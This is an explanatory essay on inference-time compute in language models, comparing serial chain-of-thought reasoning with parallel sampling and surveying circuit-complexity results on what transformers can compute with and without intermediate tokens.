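# Serial reasoning depth versus parallel sampling in inference-time compute

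## Two ways to spend computation on an answer

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained language model uses to answer a question. The same model often answers hard questions better when it uses more, especially in mathematics and programming. The two basic ways to use more are to write out a long line of reasoning before answering, with each step building on the last, and to make many separate attempts, then apply a rule that picks or assembles an answer from them.

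Both ways began as techniques for prompting ordinary models and later became part of training. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this development in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. In early experiments, models improved on arithmetic and common-sense questions by writing out steps and pooling several samples. Later systems include DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and Qwen3, which lets the user set a reasoning budget. The paper also criticizes researchers for grouping these methods under a single "budget", although they use different resources and fail in different ways. A thousand tokens in one chain differ from a thousand tokens spread over ten attempts because of how a model produces text.

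### Layers in sequence, positions in parallel

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the basic 2017 model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses an operation called attention to update every position in the text with information from other positions, then applies a small network to each position separately. The half of the 2017 model that generated text had six layers, and today's large models have dozens. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one next token.

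The layers have to run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input, but the positions within a layer don't have to. In a recurrent network, the older design, the computation for the tenth word needs the result for the ninth. *Syntactically Supervised Transformers for Faster Neural Machine Translation* (2019) contrasts this with the part of a transformer that reads the source text, where no position depends on its neighbour's result in the same layer, so the hardware can process them all together. A thousand-token prompt therefore takes far more arithmetic than a ten-token prompt, but it goes through the same number of layers in sequence.

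Training has the same advantage. The whole text already exists, so the hardware can compute the prediction at every position at once, with a mask that stops each position from using later ones. Generation lacks this advantage because, as *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) explains, the output at one position determines the next token, which is part of the input at the next position. The model therefore has to finish the pass that produces a token before it can process that token.

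When a model generates a token, it can use the tokens already written and, through attention, intermediate results stored at earlier positions. The code in *Fast Transformer Decoding* keeps such a store. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the limit when it says that only the written token passes from one step to the next, and that the lists of numbers inside the model move up through the layers but never forward in time. Each layer can read only what the layers beneath it produced, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if it is written as a token and fed back in as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this central to its account and describes the written reasoning as the model's working memory.

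Each token a model writes adds another forward pass through all its layers. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a model that generates T tokens sends the input's information through T forward passes in sequence, while a model that answers at once uses only one. With six layers and a thousand tokens, the path can be up to 6,000 layers long, and each layer can depend on the one before.

### The methods on one puzzle

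A small puzzle is enough to show the methods at work. Which whole number below 100 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, remainder 3 when divided by 5, and remainder 2 when divided by 7? The answer is 23. Suppose that a model makes five independent attempts and that these end in 8, 23, 53, 8 and 38. (All four wrong answers satisfy the first two conditions and slip on the seven.)

| Term | Meaning | On the puzzle |
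|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The intermediate tokens a model writes and reads back before it gives its answer | The model lists 2, 9, 16 and 23, which leave remainder 2 on division by 7, and tests each against the other conditions |
| Parallel sampling | Several independent attempts at one question, followed by a choice among them or a combination of their answers | The five attempts above |
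| Majority vote | Parallel sampling that takes the most frequent final answer | 8 wins with two votes, and is wrong |
| Verifier | A test, proof checker or model that judges whether an attempt is correct | A short program divides each answer by 3, 5 and 7 and accepts only 23 |
| Best-of-n | Parallel sampling in which a scoring rule picks one of n attempts | With a point for each correct remainder, 23 scores three, the others two, and the rule picks 23 |
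| Coverage (pass@k) | The probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which | This batch of five counts as a success, because 23 is in it |

The winner of a majority vote need not have a majority (here it has two votes out of five), so Hariri and colleagues prefer the word "plurality", though the older name has stuck. A vote needs no verifier, only answers that can be compared, so it works for numbers but hardly at all for essays. Best-of-n depends entirely on the scoring rule, and a rule that rewarded confident prose could just as well have picked 53.

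Coverage counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, even if the system cannot tell which one. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 responses to each of 120 competition mathematics questions from each of 20 model configurations. Median coverage rose from 56.49% with one attempt to 82.08% with 80. The configuration with the best single-attempt accuracy, 75.56%, reached 91.67% coverage, but a majority vote over the same 80 responses reached only 78.33% accuracy. Choosing the response with the highest average token log probability gave 65.83%, which is lower than the accuracy of a single attempt. Coverage is an upper limit on the accuracy of any rule that must select one of the attempts, and a system without a good verifier can fall far below it.

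The two ways also differ in how far a mistake spreads. In a single chain, an early mistake stays in the text the model continues from, and only a later correction in the same chain can undo it. Independent attempts share nothing until all have finished, so a mistake in one does not affect the others, but a discovery in one cannot help them either. Methods that score unfinished attempts, drop some and extend others are intermediate.

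### Total work and serial depth

Computer scientists had terms for this difference long before language models. In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs describe an algorithm by its work W, the total number of operations, and its depth D, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. They call the ratio W/D the algorithm's parallelism, which indicates how many processors it can keep busy on average. The terms total work, serial depth and parallel width apply the same distinction to language models. Width is the amount of computation that can run at the same time because no part needs another's result.

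Suppose two jobs each require a thousand additions, and every addition counts as one operation, whatever the size of the numbers. The first job is to add a thousand separate pairs of numbers. The second starts with 196 and repeatedly adds the current number to its reverse, giving 887, then 1,675, and so on. One processor needs a thousand steps for either job. A hundred processors can finish the first in ten steps, but they still need a thousand for the second, because each addition needs the result of the previous one, so only one processor can work at a time.

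The two jobs have equal work. The first has depth 1 and the second has depth 1,000.

The digit reversal in the second job matters because plain addition can be done in parallel, even though each sum in a running total seems to need the one before it. Blelloch and Maggs add sixteen numbers in pairs, with eight additions at once, then four, then two, then one. This takes fifteen additions, the same as a running total, but has a depth of 4 instead of 15. It works because the way the numbers are grouped does not affect their sum. Reversing the digits removes this freedom to regroup. Depth is a property of a method, so a job that looks serial may have a shallower method that nobody has found yet. Proving that no shallow method exists is much harder than showing that the obvious one is deep, and is a problem for complexity theory.

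With P processors, the time a job takes depends on both its total work W and its depth D. The operations can be sorted into D levels, where each level needs only results from the levels above it, and the processors can share the work of one level at a time. A level with l operations takes l/P steps, rounded up. Rounding adds at most one step per level, so the total is at most W/P + D. This is Brent's theorem, up to a constant factor. More processors shrink only the first term. The bound is 10 + 1 steps for the separate sums and 10 + 1,000 for the reversal chain.

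Work also determines roughly how much a computation costs, while depth limits how quickly it can finish. Blelloch and Maggs argue that the cost is roughly proportional to the number of processors multiplied by the time they run. They illustrate the importance of finishing quickly with a weather forecast, which is useless if it arrives after the weather it predicts.

The same accounting applies to a language model. One chain of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 forward passes, all in sequence. Five attempts of 200 tokens each also take 1,000 forward passes, but the attempts can run in parallel, so the longest sequence is 200 passes, plus whatever the final choice requires. The serial depth differs by a factor of five, while the total work is about the same, though attention has to process more earlier text late in a long chain. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025)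 illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles, whose blanks a solver can fill in independently, may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, in which each blank depends on others. Extra processors speed up only the stack. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of problem "wide" and the second "deep", and they object that the scaling literature commonly reports computation as a single number, which doesn't distinguish the two.

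### Amdahl's law

Most jobs are neither all separate sums nor all one chain. Amdahl's law gives the gain from extra processors when a job mixes the two. If s is the share of the running time, on one processor, that has to run serially, and the rest divides evenly among N processors, then

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

If a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are steps that can't be shared (s = 5%), ten workers finish in 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, a speed-up of 6.9. A hundred workers finish in 5.95 hours, a speed-up of 16.8, and a thousand finish in about 5.1 hours, a speed-up of 19.6. The speed-up never reaches 20, however many workers are added, because the 5 hours remain. A single worker working 40 times as fast would finish in 2.5 hours, which no number of ordinary workers can match.

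The law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, though his paper contains no equation. Amdahl (1967) defended the single fast processor against proposals to link many processors, basing his argument on the programs of his day. About 40% of the instructions they executed managed data, and this "housekeeping" seemed sequential to him. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third, which would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

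Two decades later, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* reported speed-ups far above what the formula allows for a job of fixed size. On a machine with 1,024 processors, his group at Sandia National Laboratories achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics applications with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, for which the formula allows only about 110 to 200. The larger speed-ups were possible because the jobs had grown. People with a bigger machine simulate a finer grid, which enlarges the parallel part of the job while the serial part stays about the same. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long one processor would have needed for the enlarged job. If a machine with N processors spends a share s′ of its time on serial steps, the speed-up is N + (1 − N)s′, or about 95 for a hundred processors and a serial share of 5%.

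Amdahl's and Gustafson's calculations are both correct, but they measure different things. Amdahl's measures how much sooner a given result arrives, while Gustafson's measures how much more work gets done in a given time. Gustafson's figure is the relevant one when many copies of a model are run to take on more questions, or to make more attempts at each question. Amdahl's limit applies when a particular result has to be ready before anything else can start.

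### From answers to research

The same choice arises on a larger scale when AI systems do research, between speed (how fast one instance of a model works) and copies (how many instances run at once). If research is like the thousand separate sums, a thousand copies achieve as much as one instance that works a thousand times as fast. If it is like the reversal chain, the copies after the first add almost nothing. Research is surely a mixture of the two, and what a given stock of AI hardware could achieve depends heavily on the proportions. No single kind of evidence settles them. A theorem can establish that certain problems need more depth as they grow, whatever the width, but it usually concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show how often a researcher meets one. Benchmark results show what a particular model gains from longer chains or more samples, mostly on questions with short answers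 that a program can check. Economic models do compare the value of a faster researcher with that of a larger team, but their results depend heavily on an assumed figure for how much people or machines achieve together when they work in parallel.

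## What a transformer can compute in a single pass

A transformer that answers in a single pass can perform only as many sequential steps as its layers allow, however long the question is. Complexity theorists used circuits to study this kind of wide, shallow computation for decades before transformers existed.

### Circuits and their classes

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT of the bits it receives. Bits enter at one end, the last gate outputs the answer, and no wire leads back to an earlier gate. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which corresponds to total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to serial depth.

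A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The circuit classes below limit how fast size and depth may grow with n. They all require polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They also require uniformity, meaning that a simple program can print the circuit for any n. Without uniformity, a family could solve problems that no program can, because each circuit could have the right answer for its length built in. Logarithms here are to base 2, so log n is 10 when n is 1,024 and about 20 when n is a million.

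| Class | What it allows | Example problem | Strictly larger than the class above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Are two strings of bits identical? | – |
| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1 | Are more than half of the bits 1? | Yes, proved |
| NC1 | Circuits of depth proportional to log n, whose gates take at most two inputs | Is a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs true for the given values? | Believed, not proved |
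| L | Programs with working memory proportional to log n | Does a path connect two points in a network of two-way links? | Believed, not proved |
| P | Programs whose running time is polynomial in n | What does a given circuit output on a given input? | Believed, not proved |

Each class contains the one above it. TC0 lies inside NC1, for instance, because a tree of two-input gates with depth proportional to log n can do the counting that a threshold gate does in one step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about the gaps between the classes. The majority problem is provably outside AC0, so the first inclusion is strict. Nobody has proved any later inclusion strict, or even ruled out that TC0 equals P. Few theorists expect the classes to coincide, but nearly every claim that a transformer *cannot* do something in one pass depends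 on the unproved assumption that they differ.

### From layers to gates

The central result is from Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), who proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. Their main assumption is that each value in the model fits in c log n bits, where n is the length of the text and c is a constant. Real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* why theorists usually let the number of bits grow with n. If attention spreads evenly over n positions, each gets a weight of 1/n, which a fixed number of bits rounds to zero once the text is long enough. c log n bits are also enough to identify any position in the text, but not to store the whole text.

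The proof converts the transformer into a circuit layer by layer, mainly by using lookup tables. Suppose n is 1,024 and a function takes 20 bits as input. It has 2^20 possible inputs, which is n², or about a million. A circuit can use one AND gate to detect each possible input, and one OR gate per output bit to combine the outputs of the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. Counting the NOT gates at the start, the depth is 3. A circuit can therefore compute any function of a few values inside the model, however complicated, with depth 3 and a polynomial number of gates.

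Attention needs more than tables. If h_j is the content of position j, and s measures how relevant one position is to another, then position i receives the weighted average

a_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j) h_j / Z_i, where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j).

The circuit computes one layer as follows, for all positions at once:

1. Lookup tables give the relevance s for every pair of positions, at depth 3.
2. The circuit adds n relevance scores to get Z_i. A table would be far too large here, because the sum depends on n values. Threshold gates can do it, since a bank of them, one for each k, counts the ones in a column of binary digits in a single step, and a fixed number of further steps combines the columns. Call the depth of this sum D.
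3. Tables divide each score by Z_i and multiply it by h_j, at depth 3.
4. A second sum over n terms gives a_i, at depth D.
5. Tables apply the small network that follows attention, at depth 3.

One layer thus has a depth of 9 + 2D. Encoding the input adds 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d. For 32 layers, this is 291 + 64D. A longer prompt makes the circuit larger but leaves its depth constant, as membership in TC0 requires. The bound also holds if the model's width grows as a polynomial in n, because a wider layer only adds more products and longer sums.

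A transformer's numerical precision affects what it can compute in a single pass more than its width does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, analysed models that keep a constant number of bits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. These models can compute only functions in AC0, so on a long enough input they can't count, or even tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. Rounding after each addition also makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, which breaks step 2 of the TC0 proof. Li and colleagues repaired the proof for fixed-point numbers with a logarithmic number of bits, but left the floating-point case open.

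### Shuffling five objects

The standard example of a problem that seems too hard for a single pass is tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Suppose balls a, b, c, d and e start in positions 1 to 5, and we swap positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The row becomes c b a d e, then c b e d a, then c d e b a, so ball a ends in position 5. If the first two swaps are reversed, it ends in position 3. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the earlier ones, so the obvious method is to apply them one at a time. Tracking a light switch through a thousand instructions to flip it or leave it alone is much easier, because only the number of flips matters and threshold gates can count them all at once.

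The steps in the shuffle can be combined in parallel, even though they seem to depend on each other. Two neighbouring swaps combine into one permutation (a rearrangement of the five objects), which can be computed without knowing the arrangement before them. The permutations must stay in order, but their grouping doesn't matter, so they can be combined in pairs like the sixteen numbers in the sum. A list of 1,024 shrinks to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds one permutation is left. Each round takes a small fixed depth, so the problem is in NC1.

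A theorem that Barrington proved in 1986 makes it unlikely that a cleverer method could need only a constant number of rounds. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012), a thesis that uses the theorem, states that any circuit of depth d with two-input gates can be turned into a list of at most 4^d permutations of five objects. Applied in order, the permutations produce one fixed cycle through all five objects if the circuit outputs 1, and leave everything in place if it outputs 0. Applying a permutation P, then a permutation Q, then undoing P, then undoing Q imitates an AND gate. If either permutation is missing because its half of the circuit gave 0, the rest cancels out. If both are present and suitably chosen, the result is a cycle through all five objects, which the next gate can use. With four objects or fewer, repeating this construction eventually leaves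 everything in place. Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth log n gives a list of 4^(log n) = n² permutations, which is still polynomial.

Composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be reduced to it. If TC0 circuits could compose these permutations for lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can do this task in one pass at every length. The argument doesn't establish any limit if the classes are equal. Limits on harder problems can be proved from assumptions that are more likely to be true. For example, a single pass can't evaluate arbitrary circuits if TC0 differs from P.

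Many ordinary reasoning tasks involve the same computation as the shuffle. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that it arises in Python code that swaps list entries and in stories where five people trade coins. They also prove that tracking a chessboard is just as hard if each move names only its starting and target squares, because a fixed series of moves can carry out any permutation of five pieces. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the shuffle as its test case for the same reason. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, transformers that answered without intermediate steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking one of the five positions at random. Both Merrill and colleagues and Li and colleagues call such problems inherently sequential or serial. A stricter definition of "inherently serial" excludes every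 problem that circuits of polylogarithmic depth can solve, including the shuffle, since ten rounds are enough to combine a thousand permutations.

### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. A transformer can train on all positions in parallel because its depth doesn't grow with the length of the text, and this fixed depth also lets a TC0 circuit simulate it. They also mention that the limits might help if a narrower range of possible computations makes learning easier, but they have no evidence for this.

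State-space models, a family that includes Mamba, pass a state from each token to the next, as older recurrent networks did. Each new state is the old state times a matrix, plus a contribution from the current token. Because this update is linear, each state can be written as a sum of products, and hardware can compute all these sums in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions, in which the matrix is either independent of the input or diagonal, are still limited to TC0 despite this recurrence. In their experiments, neither transformers nor state-space models learned to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, while a plain recurrent network learned to do so with one layer.

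The same paper also shows that a small change is enough to avoid this limit. When the full matrix depended on the current token, one layer was enough to learn the task, and the model remained about as easy to run in parallel as other state-space models. Matrices, like permutations, can be combined in pairs, so combining n of them takes about log n rounds. The tradeoff is therefore strict only for architectures with constant depth. An architecture whose depth grows slightly with input length can keep most of the parallelism and still solve problems that are probably outside TC0.

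### Wider or deeper

Extra width doesn't overcome the limit set by depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 when its width grows as any polynomial in n. This holds whether the width comes from longer lists of numbers at each position or from padding tokens, which are blank symbols added to the input to give the model more positions to compute in.

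Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, show that fixed-depth transformers padded with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Padding lets the model reach this upper limit but does not raise it. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that padding is needed because attention compares positions in pairs. This limits each layer to about n² parallel operations on an input of length n, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. They also find that, with enough padding, neither the model's width nor its type of attention changes the class of problems it can solve. Precision determines whether that class is AC0 or TC0, and only additional depth can expand it further.

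The additional depth can be small. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer can recognize every regular language if its number of layers grows with log n, where n is the input length. A regular language is any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading from left to right. The five-ball shuffle is one example, with the 120 possible arrangements as the states. The model can gain the extra depth by repeating a block of layers more often on longer inputs. The construction needs 4⌈log n⌉ + 5 layers, so doubling the input length adds four layers.

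Log-depth transformers can also solve graph connectivity, which means determining whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. The model first records which points are directly linked. In the next round, it records a path of up to two links from i to j if some point k has a link from i and a link to j. Each further round doubles the maximum path length, to four links, then eight, so a network of 1,000 points needs ten rounds of two layers each, plus 18 layers for preparation and readout. Even log-depth transformers cannot solve some problems in P, unless P contains no inherently serial problems.

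Merrill and Sabharwal then trained ordinary transformers on a task closely related to the shuffle, using the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. One series of models varied depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and the other varied width from 128 to 1,024 at 6 layers. For each setting, they recorded the longest list on which the best model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling the list length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width added about seven permutations to the list. By their fitted lines, a 24-layer model can handle a list of roughly 310 permutations, and a 6-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match it. The width estimate is an extreme extrapolation from four widths, but the two trends clearly differ.

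### Deep models and finite inputs

All these limits are asymptotic. They show that a fixed-depth model must fail once the input is long enough, but they don't show at what length, and real models have many layers and a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal conceded this from the start. Strobl and colleagues reply that maximum lengths keep growing, and that some predicted failures appear on short inputs: transformers have failed to learn whether strings of just 2 to 50 bits contain an odd or even number of ones. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the odd-or-even problem is in TC0, so the TC0 bound can't explain the failure, and Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough for the problem in their experiments.

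The log-depth constructions give a more exact answer because they also show how large an input a given number of layers can handle. By the layer counts in the theorems, 32 layers suffice for any regular language on inputs of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers suffice for up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which ignores the rounding up of log n.) For connectivity, the limits are 128 points with 32 layers and about 2.1 billion with 80. Merrill and Sabharwal call the 80-layer limits practically unbounded, which is fair for regular languages but not for connectivity. Their connectivity method needs n³ padding tokens, about two million for 128 points and around 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so memory would limit the input size long before depth did.

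These figures are guarantees, and a trained model may do better. With 24 layers, the construction handles lists of only 16 permutations, a small fraction of what trained 24-layer models handled. So the objection largely succeeds for problems like the shuffle, because a modern model may have enough layers for any list it is likely to be given, provided it learns the method in training. The objection is much weaker for problems with no shallow method. Repeatedly adding a number to its reverse may be one such problem. If it really has no shortcut, a model with 80 layers can't complete even a modest chain of a thousand steps in one pass.

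### Bounds that need no conjecture

The earliest proven limits on transformers concern a single layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that one layer can't reliably compose two functions, such as looking up a person's mother and then the mother's birthplace, once the tables of possible inputs are larger than the layer's parameters.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this result to any constant number of layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups, where each result helps determine where to look next. They proved that a model with L layers fails on inputs of n tokens whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head and p the number of bits per value. A model with L + 1 layers can succeed with a size that grows only as a power of log n.

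The proof relies on the mask that prevents each position from using later ones. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order of use and ends with the query. The positions that hold a table therefore receive no information about which entry matters, and each can pass on only a limited number of bits per layer. Chen and colleagues show that after L layers, some inputs with different answers still produce the same values at the final position.

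The proof needs no unproved assumptions, but the bound applies only at impractical sizes. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem covers even a tiny model with Hdp = 10 only if its prompt has at least 10^256 tokens. The result also applies only to models with the mask. A transformer without it can perform the same chain of lookups with a number of layers proportional to log L, and proving a comparable bound for such models would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

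## How intermediate steps add serial computation

A model that writes down its intermediate results can complete chains of dependent steps that are too long for a single pass, because each token it writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. Writing T tokens therefore allows about T times the depth of one pass.

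This channel carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. So a chain of thought adds depth only if the problem breaks into steps whose results each fit into a few tokens.

### A machine run one token at a time

The five-ball shuffle is a problem of this kind. It is a finite-state machine, the sort of machine that recognizes regular languages. The current arrangement and the next swap determine the next arrangement. Suppose the vocabulary has one token for each arrangement, and take the same three swaps as before.

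| Pass | Arrangement in the last token | Swap that attention fetches | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c d e | positions 1 and 3 | c b a d e |
| 2 | c b a d e | positions 3 and 5 | c b e d a |
| 3 | c b e d a | positions 2 and 4 | c d e b a |

Each pass has to fetch one swap and look up one result. The lookup table has 1,200 entries (120 arrangements times 10 possible swaps), however long the list of swaps is. So a fixed number of layers is enough for lists of any length, as long as the model writes one token per swap.

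Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that this works for every finite-state machine, using n + 1 steps for an input of n symbols. The hard part is fetching the right symbol. Attention computes averages, so a count k reaches the model as a fraction such as 1/k, and fractions from different positions have different denominators. Merrill and Sabharwal turn a number x into the list (x, 1, −x, −1) and scale the list to length 1, which cancels any common denominator. The inner product of the lists for x and y is then

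(xy + 1) / √((x² + 1)(y² + 1)),

which equals 1 only if x = y. Attention scores are inner products, so the matching position gets the highest score.

The margin can be very small. The inner product is 0.99 for 2 and 3, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about 5 × 10^−13 below 1, far too close to distinguish from 1 with 16-bit numbers. The proof avoids this by letting the number of bits grow with log n and by assuming that attention always picks the highest score exactly. It also needs layers that can normalize a chosen part of their input, a slight generalization of the usual design.

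A Turing machine is more powerful than a finite-state machine because it can also write on a tape of unlimited length. The transformer doesn't store the tape. Each token it writes records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the machine's head moved. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize how the next pass works out which symbol is under the head:

1. Add up all the moves so far to find the head's position.
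2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose a Turing machine's head starts on cell 1 and the first three tokens record "write 1, move right", "write 0, move right" and "write 1, move left". The moves add up to one cell to the right, so the head is now on cell 2. The machine was last there at its second step, when it wrote 0, so the cell holds 0. A cell the head has never visited still holds its original content. Finding the head's position and the symbol under it takes a fixed number of layers, so t steps of the machine take t tokens, plus the tokens of the answer.

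### How much each number of steps adds

The computational power a chain of thought adds depends on how fast its length grows with the input length. In the table below, n is the input length and the numbers inside the model have about log n bits. TC^k is defined like TC0, except that the depth may grow as (log n)^k. The union of TC^k over all k is called NC, and problems outside it are inherently serial.

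| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to (log n)^k | Only problems in TC^(k−1) |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal could show only that models writing about log n tokens stay within L, which may be larger than TC0. Li and colleagues lowered the limit to TC0 in 2024, and Merrill and Sabharwal restated the result in 2025 for uniform circuits. The limit holds because there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to check them all. If each token is a single bit and n is 1,024, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains. For each chain, the circuit checks whether the model would have written each token after the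 ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The checks run in parallel, so the circuit's depth stays constant.

The theorem rules out only that a chain growing no faster than log n can take a model beyond TC0 on inputs of every length. Ten written tokens may well help a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible chains of log2 n tokens is roughly n^16.6, which is polynomial in n, so the theorem holds. But ten tokens can already form 10^50 chains, and nobody could build a circuit that large.

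Longer chains have too many possible versions to check all at once, but the same method works on shorter blocks. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, divide a chain of (log n)^k tokens into blocks of log n tokens. Each block can be computed in constant depth, and there are about (log n)^(k−1) blocks, which gives the third row of the table.

A chain of length proportional to n solves the shuffle at every length, which no fixed-depth model can do in a single pass if TC0 and NC1 differ. The 2023 paper also gives limits on what such chains can do. To simulate a model that writes t tokens, an ordinary computer can compare each position with all the earlier ones, which takes about n² + t² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. It can also store only the written tokens and recompute everything else, which takes memory proportional to t + log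 n. Chains of linear length therefore can't solve any problem that needs much more than n² time or more than linear memory.

When the number of intermediate tokens is polynomial in the input length, the upper and lower bounds match, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Transformers can then solve exactly the problems in P, which Merrill and Sabharwal believe was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. This result only shows what is possible in principle. In this construction, an algorithm that takes n³ steps would need a billion written tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running so many passes of a large model is probably impractical. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with no limit on the number of tokens can simulate any Turing machine, even with ordinary attention.

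### One gate per token

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. If a circuit has T gates, where T is at most polynomial in n, a transformer with a constant number of layers can compute the same function by writing about T tokens, each the output of one gate. For example, to compute "x₂ and not x₁" on the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the model first writes 1, the output of the NOT gate. In the next pass, attention retrieves this 1 and the value of x₂, the small network computes their AND, and the model writes the answer, 1.

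The theorem requires only a constant number of bits per number, and the lists of numbers need to grow only in proportion to log n, which is enough to give every position its own code. But it lets the weights differ for each input length. The codes that mark the positions store the circuit's wiring by specifying at each point which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs more bits, but a single set of weights handles inputs of every length.

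A wider model can do more with each token, but the number of tokens still determines how many steps can follow one another. Li and colleagues also show that if the lists can grow polynomially with n and the numbers have about log n bits, then T tokens are exactly equivalent to T + 1 gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0. For chains of n^k tokens, where k is fixed, the wider model can solve strictly more problems than the narrow one, and this result needs no unproved assumption.

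### How many tokens a problem needs

The limits in the table also give lower bounds on chain length. Problems outside TC0 need more than log n tokens, and the shuffle is one of these problems if TC0 and NC1 differ. Circuit evaluation is among the hardest problems in P, so it needs more tokens than any fixed power of log n if P contains any inherently serial problems. The known method for the shuffle uses n tokens, far more than the lower bound of just above log n.

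Finding a path through a network of one-way links has a similar gap. The 2023 construction uses about n² tokens because a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach each piece of data, which makes it slower than an ordinary computer at searching a network. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect fewer would be enough.

Some lower bounds on the number of tokens don't depend on conjectures. A computer can simulate t tokens in about n² + t² operations, so any problem that takes about n⁴ operations requires close to n² tokens. Such problems provably exist, although the known proofs construct artificial ones. For more natural problems, the bounds usually depend on open questions. For example, chains of linear length can recognize every context-free language (the patterns that nested grammars describe, such as correctly matched brackets) only if an algorithm can do so in about n² time, and the best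 known algorithms are slower.

Research on how many steps individual problems need is recent. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite *Lower bounds for chain-of-thought reasoning in hard-attention transformers* (2025), which gives the minimum number of steps for a range of natural algorithmic problems. As the title indicates, its bounds apply to models with hard attention, where each attention head uses only the highest-scoring positions.

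### Depth without written tokens

A model can also gain depth by repeating a block of layers before it writes anything. A looped transformer feeds the block's output vectors at every position back in as input, without reducing them to tokens. A related method, Coconut, feeds the last vector back in place of the next token. Researchers call both methods "latent" reasoning because the intermediate results never appear as text.

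Looping is especially powerful when combined with padding, which can't take a fixed-depth model beyond TC0 on its own. In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that models with polynomial padding and (log n)^d loops, for d of at least 1, solve exactly the problems in TC^d. The proof uses the problem of evaluating a given circuit of depth (log n)^d. The loops evaluate the circuit level by level, and the padding provides room to translate any other problem in TC^d into this one. If d can be any fixed number, these models can solve all the problems in NC, which means every problem that isn't inherently serial.

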